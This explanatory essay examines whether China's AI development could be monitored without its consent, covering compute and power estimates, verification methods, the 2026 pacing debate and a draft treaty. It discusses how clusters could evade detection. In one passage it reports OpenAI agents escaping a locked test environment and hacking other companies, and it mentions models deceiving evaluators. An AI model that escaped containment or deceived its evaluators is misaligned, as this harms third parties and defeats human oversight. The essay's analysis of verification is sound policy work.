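# Can AI Research in China Be Monitored Without China's Consent?

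## What would have to be observed, and what monitoring without consent means

Monitoring China's AI research without China's consent means gathering evidence about AI development there while the government admits no inspectors and provides no electricity records, lists of chips or other access. Foreign intelligence agencies, research institutes and journalists already do some of this. It has become more important because of proposals for a pause, meaning an agreed halt or cap on developing more capable AI, or for a slowdown, which is a weaker version. A government that holds back its own companies will want to know whether the other side is doing the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways Washington and Beijing might check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. It concludes that checking is likely feasible,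 given strong political will and some participation from the monitored countries. How much is possible without that participation is a narrower and harder question.

### Data centers, chips and training runs

Large-scale AI development happens in data centers, which are buildings full of computers. According to the think tank IFP, each rack holds several dozen computers, along with network switches, power supplies and backup batteries, and the racks stand in corridors of dozens or hundreds. A large data center can need 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity or more, roughly what 75,000 homes use.

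Many data centers handle email, banking or video and have little to do with AI. AI data centers differ in their chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications at the same time. Analysts usually measure stocks of these chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. In January 2026 the research institute Epoch AI put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

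An AI model is a very long list of numbers, and training is the process of setting them. Chips process enormous quantities of text, images or practice problems and adjust the numbers slightly at each step. A training run is the sustained computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. Large runs last weeks or months. Patel and Nishball (2024) explain in *100,000 H100 Clusters* that developers generally put the chips close together because they must exchange results constantly.

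Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, and it can run on the same hardware as training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data center where Meta installed 83,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, and notes that the cluster can be used for either training or inference.

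Much AI research doesn't need such a building. A few dozen or a few hundred chips can be enough to test ideas on small models, improve training methods, prepare data, or adapt a model that someone else has published. The computing needed for a given result also tends to fall over time.

### Four tasks that need different evidence

An outsider who wants to know what AI development is under way in China has to find the facilities, count their chips, determine what the chips are doing, and judge how capable the resulting models are. No single observation is enough for all four tasks, though people often speak of "detecting AI development" as if one were.

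Finding a facility means establishing that a data center exists and where it is. Under an agreement, the difficult cases would be undeclared facilities, which are data centers that a state has not reported, whether or not it is deliberately hiding them.

The number of chips inside a site usually has to be inferred. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute usually does this. It finds sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, studies the images along with permits and company disclosures, and then uses models to estimate power, computing capacity and cost. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. That estimate relies on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, and assumptions about which chips Huawei had available and how efficient they are. An error in any of these carries through to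 the chip count.

Finding out what the chips are doing is a separate problem. The estimate for Horinger would be the same whether Huawei's chips spent the year training a new model or running an old one for customers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes unauthorized data centers from unauthorized training runs, because a forbidden run can take place in a known data center.

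How hard it is to judge a model's capability depends mostly on whether its developer releases it. Anyone can test a released model, but outsiders have to rely on leaks and guesses if the company keeps it for internal use. Knowing a model's capability does not settle the other monitoring questions. The Chinese company DeepSeek has made its models public, for example, but analysts still argue about its hardware. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* used a leaked transcript, technical papers and supply-chain data to work out what the company could realistically do with the computing resources it reported.

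Some monitoring can be done without observing data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect that tracking chips through the supply chain would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because few companies make the chips and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites.

### How much computing, and how much electricity

Compute is the computing work that goes into building or running an AI system. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as one multiplication. For a training run the sum is simple:

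compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × share of peak achieved × time

Chips never sustain their peak speed, since they spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and Patel and Nishball report that AI companies achieve about 40% of it on very large runs. A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore performs

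100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

and reaches 10²⁶ FLOP after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. In the same time 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and 100 chips reach 10²³.

Totals like these matter because lawmakers have begun to base rules on them. A compute threshold is the amount of compute, or the size of cluster, above which an agreement would forbid or supervise an activity. The European Union already has one in domestic law. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", though its developer may contest this. On the figures above, 10,000 H100s would reach that threshold in a month. Patel and Nishball estimate that OpenAI spent about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on GPT-4, using about 20,000 chips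 of an older type for 90 to 100 days.

An outsider who knew the number of chips and the exact dates of a training run, but not the number format, could still be wrong about the compute by a factor of 1.75. H100s run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and companies achieve up to 35% of that higher peak. At that rate, the 10²⁶ run would take about 17 days instead of 29.

Electricity is the most useful link between the formula and anything visible from outside. Patel and Nishball estimate that an H100 draws 700 watts, the rest of the server adds about 575 watts per chip, and storage, switches and other equipment add roughly another 10%. That comes to about 1,400 watts per chip, or 140 MW for 100,000 chips, which they round up to 150. SemiAnalysis' *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt Scale* gives 30 MW for a Meta cluster of 24,000 H100s, or 12.5 MW per 10,000. Reasonable ranges are thus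 10 to 15 MW for 10,000 chips and 130 to 150 MW for 100,000. Both sources come from the same research firm, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent.

Other publications give quite different numbers for what sounds like the same thing, mostly because they measure at different points:

- The figures above are for IT power, the demand of the computing equipment alone. Cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*, so a site with 150 MW of IT power may need a supply of 180 to 225 MW. Cooling demand also rises in summer.
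- Capacity is a maximum. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80% of it. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 1* gives over 80% for AI training and 50 to 60% for ordinary cloud computing.

The type of chip matters more than either. Ardestani and colleagues found that the GB200 delivers twice the H100's performance per watt, so Meta's 150 MW would provide as much compute as roughly 200,000 H100s. Huawei's chips are less efficient than the H100. Epoch AI's numbers for Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, imply about 2,100 watts per H100-equivalent, so a megawatt there would provide little more than a third of the compute that a megawatt provides at Meta's site. Estimating chip counts from power use therefore requires knowing, or guessing, which chips are in the building.

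The operator's power settings add further doubt. Meta's engineers calculated that they would get the most computing from a fixed supply of power by limiting each chip to 80% of its maximum and installing more chips.

### What each method needs from the host

Wasil and colleagues list ten ways of checking on AI development and sort them by whether they need no access, the permission of the suspected state, or special rules for chip hardware. For a country that admits nobody, a finer scale of access is useful:

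| What the host must allow | Methods | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Satellite images, including infrared; intercepted communications; insiders; foreign customs and bank records; published models and papers | Finding sites, estimating chip numbers, testing released models |
| Use of its airspace | Aircraft with cameras or heat sensors | A closer look at suspect sites |
| Access to utility records | Electricity supplied to a site or region | Estimating chip numbers, possibly spotting unusual activity |
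| Entry | Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers; cameras on site | All four tasks, with enough access |

Electricity data can belong in more than one row, depending on how it is obtained. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods that need no permission, because a foreign service might steal grid data or measure the grid with its own devices. They describe the method as plausible in theory but unproven in practice.

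Hardware rules are hard to place on this scale because they depend on the manufacturer's consent. Chipmakers could build chips that report their location or signal forbidden uses. The United States might arrange this with Nvidia without Beijing's consent, but it could not do so with Huawei. The advanced chips already in circulation lack such features.

The older arms control term for part of the top row is "national technical means", meaning a state's own remote tools for checking on other states, such as satellites and signals interception. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, limits the term to technology and lists spies, whistleblowers and the tracking of purchases separately. Wasil and colleagues extend it to whistleblowers, customs data and financial intelligence. Monitoring without consent is broader still, since it includes what private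 organizations find out.

The nuclear record is an imperfect precedent for monitoring without consent. The first American–Soviet arms treaties relied on national technical means alone, but Baker explains that arms control treaties have often banned interference with those means, such as jamming satellites or putting nets over mobile missiles. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has a similar clause for AI. A government that signs such a clause admits no inspectors, but it agrees not to use camouflage that it would otherwise be free to use.

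### Watching a rival and verifying an agreement

States monitor their rivals all the time, with or without treaties. This monitoring produces estimates, which can be useful even when they are rough. If an agency misses a data center this year and finds it next year, it corrects its estimate.

Verification means judging from evidence whether a party is keeping a commitment. Monitoring supplies the evidence, but verification also requires a definite rule to compare it with, and the evidence has to arrive in time. A warning is of little use if it arrives after the breakout time has run out, which is the period a cheating state needs to get from the start of a violation to a decisive result.

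The evidence may also have to persuade other governments. Baker points out that satellite images can be ambiguous and that documents from a national intelligence agency might be fake. Nuclear treaties therefore often let verifiers request more information, and some let them visit a suspect site.

Verifiers also work from declarations, the reports that a state files about its own facilities. Even a false declaration helps, because it gives verifiers specific claims to check. Baker cites Syria, which told international nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. Without an agreement, verifiers would have no such declarations to compare with the evidence.

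The outside parties differ in what they can collect and what they can show others. Intelligence agencies can collect the most, including through intercepts and human sources. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* assumes that they probably already know where the large AI data centers are. This is plausible, but agencies can rarely publish the evidence that would test it.

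Research institutes work openly, using commercial images and public documents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites in September 2026, which together held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Journalists and specialist newsletters add information from leaks and interviews, which varies in reliability.

Suppliers have records of what they sold. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* noted from Nvidia's results that the company sold no H20 chips, a model designed for the Chinese market, in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025. Data centers also contain many specialized components besides chips, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the records of the companies that make them to look for hidden sites. Such records cover only a company's own customers, so they omit smuggled goods and equipment that Chinese firms make for themselves.

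## The view that a pause China could secretly break should be refused

Outsiders can see only part of what happens in Chinese data centers, and some Americans oppose a pause for that reason. They fear that American companies would obey the agreement while Chinese companies carried on in secret. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A pause restrains only the countries that keep it. (This is true of treaties in general.)
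2. China could continue forbidden AI development without outsiders noticing. (A claim about technology.)
3. Beijing would refuse inspectors, or admit them and mislead them. (A claim about Chinese intentions.)
4. A country that cheated would gain a large advantage, which might be permanent. (A claim about the stakes.)
5. The country that complied would therefore end up worse off than in an open race. (The conclusion.)

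Few people dispute that a pause restrains only those who comply with it. Whether China could secretly continue AI research depends on what the pause forbids, because a small research team is much easier to hide than a data center that uses as much power as a town. A government that intends to comply may still refuse inspectors to protect military or commercial secrets, so the argument for refusing a pause also assumes that China would want to cheat.

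The conclusion also depends on an open race being tolerable. Someone who expects the race to end in disaster for everyone might accept a fair risk that the other side would cheat. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models this choice for two players. The result depends on the gap in capability between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. In some cases both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other won't. In others the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. As the winner's advantage grows, any agreement is rational in fewer cases. How much cheating a pause could survive also depends on how fast the cheater could advance.

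### Refusing every pause

The strong form of the argument rules out any pause, however short or modest. Dossier's August 2026 column *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* comes closest to stating it in full. Its author calls a pacing agreement with China "unverifiable by its nature" and expects it to slow only the United States. He argues that AI gives off no gases a satellite could detect, and that inspectors could not check the companies in so large an authoritarian country.

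The point about satellites is hasty, because Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site relied partly on satellite images. Dossier also compares the plan to the Paris climate agreement, but much of the complaint about that agreement is that China openly promised less than the United States did. That is a reason to reject bad terms, whether or not monitoring improves.

Donald Trump reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September, according to The New Indian Express. Later that month, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," CBS News reported. Someone with this view might refuse even a pause that China honored, because it would delay winning. Leavy (2026) sided with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

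Other American politicians mostly talk about the stakes and say less about cheating. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter." He also called the September talks with Beijing "very successful," and The Indian Express reported that the two governments agreed there to open a dialogue on AI. Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer has written that "we need to keep building the infrastructure that allows us to lead." His argument for building data centers would apply whether or not China could secretly break an agreement.

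### The dispute over pacing in 2026

Much of this responded to proposals from inside the AI companies. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare.

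On July 28, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier." Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signers urged Washington to back international work on technical tools and forms of governance that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They did not ask anyone to pause, but wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The tools would include ways of checking on other countries, so the worry that China might cheat is partly a reason to do what the signers asked.

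Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers, but he now wants to slow progress so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, and that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance." He adds that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

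*Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) critically quotes Amodei's passage on China. Amodei argues that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), because beyond that point "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead." He expects those projects to run the safety risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If they escaped those risks, he writes, China could "militarily dominate democracies," for example with AI-driven drones.

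According to The New Indian Express, the essay describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. An intermediate level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Amodei models it on SALT, the American–Soviet talks that capped missile numbers. The column objects that nobody can measure the rate of self-improvement from outside, whereas satellites can count missiles. Amodei concedes that limits on the inputs to AI development may be "gameable."

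The same column cites a treaty that got around a similar problem. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It didn't cover underground tests, because those could not be detected that way. An AI agreement could likewise cover only activities that outsiders can detect. Any other work China did in secret would then not violate the agreement, although it might still be dangerous.

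A speed limit on AI development would be hard to define even among friendly companies. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred the word "pacing" to "pause."

Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei within days. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax." David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025, objected for reasons that had little to do with China. He said that the leading companies could slow down without permission and that legal liability already gave them a reason to build well-behaved systems.

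### Refusing only some pauses

In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he also cites its benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Reliable inspections in China would therefore remove only one of his objections to a pause.

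Amodei is more flexible about slowing down, but the American lead leaves little room for it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Part 2 puts the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. In September he had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of a year or less doesn't give American companies that much time. To slow down for longer, on Amodei's own terms, they would need China to slow down too and some way of knowing that it had.

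The steps Anthropic has taken alone are well within the limit. The company delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, between a ninth and a quarter of the lead. It also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on more capable successors for 14 days after training. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds all this absurdly timid. He compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop rather than slow down.

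Amodei thus opposes one-sided slowdowns that are long or deep, which is a much weaker position than Dossier's. A long pause gives a cheater more months to gain ground, and a deep pause, which stops progress altogether, lets the cheater gain more each month. Neither point rules out a brief or partial slowdown.

Others mainly object to a pause that nobody can check. Jeremie and Edouard Harris founded Gladstone AI, which wrote a risk assessment for the US government in 2024. In Shapira's interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. But he expects that after an AI accident with a large death toll, Trump would negotiate directly with Xi Jinping and would have to make sure China stopped. "Today we do not have the verification technology" to do that confidently, Harris says.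 The brothers want the United States to prepare its enforcement tools beforehand.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm. If it became necessary, they would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a threshold was crossed, governments would give companies incentives to move resources away from the most dangerous work. One condition is that the policy not systematically disadvantage more cautious countries, so they want faster work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other, and a larger American lead to provide time and bargaining power. Their full report for the Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends using the new US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

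Supporters of a slowdown often start from the same fear. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), an explainer for people who favor a slowdown, begins with why one country's restraint would fail. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* presents verification technology as a way for both countries to pace AI without naive trust. These writers accept that cheating is a serious problem, but they think engineers and governments could fix the shortage of ways to detect it, while Dossier treats that shortage as permanent.

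### Chinese intentions and the value of a lead

The evidence about what Beijing wants is mixed. Hanania, in *Why Is China Not Freaking Out about AGI?*, writes that the Chinese state readily uses force against things it considers harmful, and asks why it isn't already slowing AI research. One possible answer, from Dossier, is that fear of AI has not spread in China as it has in the United States. But a Chinese national standards committee has published a safety framework that lists self-improving models, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments.

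Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that this framework is only guidance. China's binding rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms, but they give independent evaluators no continuing role inside a company, and neither do American regulations. A treaty with inspectors would ask Beijing to give foreigners access that its own independent evaluators lack. Beijing would probably be reluctant to agree, but that is weak evidence that it would break its promise if it did.

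Amodei himself thinks some agreement is possible. He told CBS News, Shultz reports, that the two countries could probably sign a treaty against using AI to make biological weapons, because "even the Chinese don't want that."

The claim about the stakes predates the pacing debate. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment." Export controls would also make cheating less rewarding, since a country short of chips can do less in secret. People who accept this reasoning have less reason to refuse a short pause while the controls are working.

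Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. A company might have the best model in September and lose that position in October. Turning a better model into military power also takes factories, minerals, energy, trained engineers and organized armed forces. Bauschard thinks the advantage that matters is a specific one, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks that the other side can't detect or recover from.

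Bauschard also finds a contradiction in the essay. Amodei warns that advanced AI could escape human control, but he assumes that China's systems would obey its government. If they might disobey, a secret project could endanger China too, and cheating would be less attractive than he supposes. But this would deter Beijing only if it took the risk seriously. Otherwise, it could still go ahead with a project that might endanger everyone.

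### Why Beijing might doubt an American pause

Chinese officials could make the same argument about the United States. They would be asked to trust American companies that are already ahead, in a country whose president says the winner takes everything. Even if both sides kept the pause, it might keep China in second place.

The way Amodei presented his plan gave them more reason for suspicion. In the essay that proposed coordination with Beijing, he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry called the plan a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. The state newspaper China Daily wrote that one aim was "to blunt China's AI advance," as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state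 media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reported. The newspaper also compared the companies' proposed coordination to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

State newspapers may not show what Chinese leaders think in private. Zhao also points out that when reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about the essay, it criticized "threat narratives" without taking a position on any particular way of pacing AI. He expects Beijing to weigh the safety benefits of such a proposal and its effect on China's competitive position.

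Beijing would have trouble checking American promises, too. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period concerns what its staff do with a model inside the company, which satellites cannot observe. Outside evaluators could confirm it, but Sacks has questioned the independence of METR, the best-known such group, because it shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Chinese officials can hardly be expected to rely on evaluators that a former adviser to the American president doubts. Restraint at one company also doesn't show that the country is slowing down. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was preparing to announce its delay.

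Such doubts could have consequences well beyond a failed negotiation. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might act if it came to believe American companies were close to AI with human-level abilities across the board. Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or try to disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became lasting. Amodei thinks the American lead is what makes a slowdown safe, but Beijing could see that lead as a reason to act early.

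## The view that frontier AI development is too large to hide

People who take this view argue that building frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, takes so much electricity, equipment and money that foreign governments are bound to notice. They grant that a small team with a few dozen chips can work unseen, but they aren't concerned with research on that scale. If nobody can do the research that matters in secret, China could gain little by trying to cheat.

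### Gigawatts, chillers and a short list of suppliers

A one-gigawatt (1,000 MW) site draws as much electricity as about a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI expected five American sites to reach about that size by July 2026. This forecast was too optimistic, as the largest operating site in Epoch AI's September ranking, xAI's Colossus 2, had a capacity of about 946 MW. A site of this size needs large transmission lines and substations, which satellites can photograph. A government could bury the lines, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the digging would be slow and visible.

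Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Epoch AI considers cooling equipment a key reason outsiders can find large data centers, writing that "it's hard to hide the massive chillers."

Construction takes long enough for outsiders to notice it. The sites Epoch AI tracked took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW, though the one-year figure is xAI's own projection. But large sites usually open in stages, so a developer may be training models in the first building long before the last one is built.

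A secret project would also need chips, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft treaty, think governments could monitor a supply chain this narrow fairly easily. They acknowledge two gaps in monitoring China: the country has its own emerging chip industry, and smugglers have probably already brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s.

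Finally, many people would know. A large data center depends on researchers, equipment sellers, cooling technicians and others, any of whom might talk.

### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

The United States built the atomic bomb without telling its own public, although Soviet spies found out. The AI build-out is larger relative to the economy. Epoch AI (2025) estimated that investment in AI data centers could pass $300 billion by the end of 2025, or around 1% of American GDP, compared with peaks of 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for the Apollo program. Satellites, which did not exist in the 1940s, also make large projects harder to hide.

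The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 1% covers a whole industry, and a cheating state might need only one site. Epoch AI expects the most expensive site it knows of, Microsoft's Fairwater, to cost more than $100 billion. That is about a third of the industry's total, and Microsoft is spreading it over several years. One secret frontier data center could therefore take up a smaller share of the economy than the Manhattan Project did.

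A data center's electricity use stands out less in a country with higher total demand. Epoch AI calculates that 30 GW of data centers would equal 90% of Britain's average electricity demand, 5% of America's and only 2.5% of China's. A single gigawatt is less than a thousandth of Chinese demand. Nobody would notice it in national statistics, so outsiders would have to find the site itself.

The argument is also weaker for smaller sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI concedes that many data centers under 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute," and adds that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who is using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other verification methods.

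### A treaty with much lower limits

The draft treaty shows how far the size argument can be applied in practice. Scher and three colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI fears that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades.

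The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimated compute for GPT-4. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of existing models would be banned above 10²³ FLOP. Developers have published many of those models, so governments can't stop people from using them, but they could still try to prevent major improvements.

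The treaty also limits where chips can be. Any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Scher and colleagues chose this number partly because 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned amount of compute. Larger clusters would get there much sooner:

| H100-equivalents | IT power | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Value of satellites and aircraft |
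|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | Under 3 hours | Very useful |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 1.2 days | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 12 days | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 0.14 MW | 117 days | None listed |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | 2 years | None listed |

The times and ratings come from the draft, which assumes 8-bit numbers and half of peak speed, a rate its authors call optimistic. The power figures use the earlier estimate of 1,400 watts per H100.

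A violation could therefore be far too small for the gigawatt argument to apply. A developer could break the ban in under two weeks with a thousand chips, which would use about as much electricity as a thousand homes. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could find a cluster of that size, and that finding one may become quite difficult below 100 chips. For small clusters, they rely more on sales records, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers.

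The treaty would set low limits because the compute needed for a given capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a job that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training methods. It would ban work on more efficient chips too, partly because a data center that used less electricity would be easier to hide. Without these bans, a project too large to hide today might later fit in an ordinary office building.

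Bans on research are harder to check than limits on buildings. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments might track a significant share of them. They also expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large secret effort, but a new approach to AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

### How intelligence agencies would find undeclared sites

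The treaty would create an international technical body without its own intelligence service. Each country would use its existing agencies to watch the others. Scher and colleagues see no need for the treaty to require this, because any government that feared superintelligence would already want to know who was building it.

The United States and China would each run an independent verification effort. The technical body would have to give both of them everything it received, including declarations and inspection results. American analysts could then compare China's list of data centers with what their own satellites and informants had found.

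This work would start before the treaty took effect, so that each side had a rough map of the other's clusters. On the first day, teams would go to sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents to begin monitoring and stop anyone from removing chips. They would have until day 10 to reach clusters above 1,000 and until day 100 to reach those above 100. The smallest clusters covered by the treaty could take two years.

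Unusual electricity use would be one reason to look more closely. It isn't proof of a data center, since aluminum smelters and desalination plants can use as much power as a large one. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to check that none had been converted into a data center.

Whistleblowers would matter most for detecting what satellites miss. The treaty would offer them and their families asylum and safe passage, and a government that punished them would violate it. Chinese engineers would still take a great risk by coming forward. Scher and colleagues admit that remote surveillance would not detect every dangerous violation, and that foreign agencies may not be able to learn what happens inside military facilities.

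### What would happen after a suspicion

A government that suspected a violation would first ask the other side about it. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. If the answer wasn't good enough, the accuser could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the order. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

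The weak point is that an executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. As the draft stands, China could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, but the United States still wouldn't know what was in the building.

If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. The treaty would also let a country act alone if it had "credible evidence" that someone was developing superintelligence or was about to. That country could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data center. This is meant to be a last resort, and the council would review it afterward. So if China blocked an inspection, American intelligence might have to be good enough to justify an attack, which takes much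 stronger evidence than justifying an inspection.

Scher and colleagues think inspectors would also need continuing physical access to known sites, to make sure that the chips were running old models and not training new ones. Their treaty uses the size of AI projects to help find the sites, but it depends on China's consent for most of the steps after that.

### Deterrence without inspectors

Another proposal does not require that consent. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposed that rival powers deter each other by threatening to disable any project that came close to superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

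AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) sets out the reasoning behind deterrence. Whoever controls superintelligence first is likely to dominate the world. Knowing this, other powers watch for signs that a rival is getting close and sabotage its project if they see any, starting with covert interference or cyberattacks and escalating to missile strikes if necessary. Since each side expects this response, neither should try to win outright.

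A country that suffers a nuclear attack knows about it and can retaliate. Under MAIM, a country has to respond before its rival succeeds, so each side must be able to see the other's progress. The proposal relies on spying for much of this, as well as on tracking chips and data centers. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that the shared motive for sabotage would produce the form of strategic stability it is meant to.

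AI Frontiers argues that both countries would be prone to misjudge what they saw. Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips and attack, even though Beijing was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design that mattered more than any number of chips. The main example is R1, a model DeepSeek released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than its American competitors. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised them.

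R1 shows how little hardware an important advance can take, though it wasn't a secret superintelligence project. The draft treaty puts R1's training at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the treaty's assumptions, 10,000 chips could do that in five days, drawing about 14 MW.

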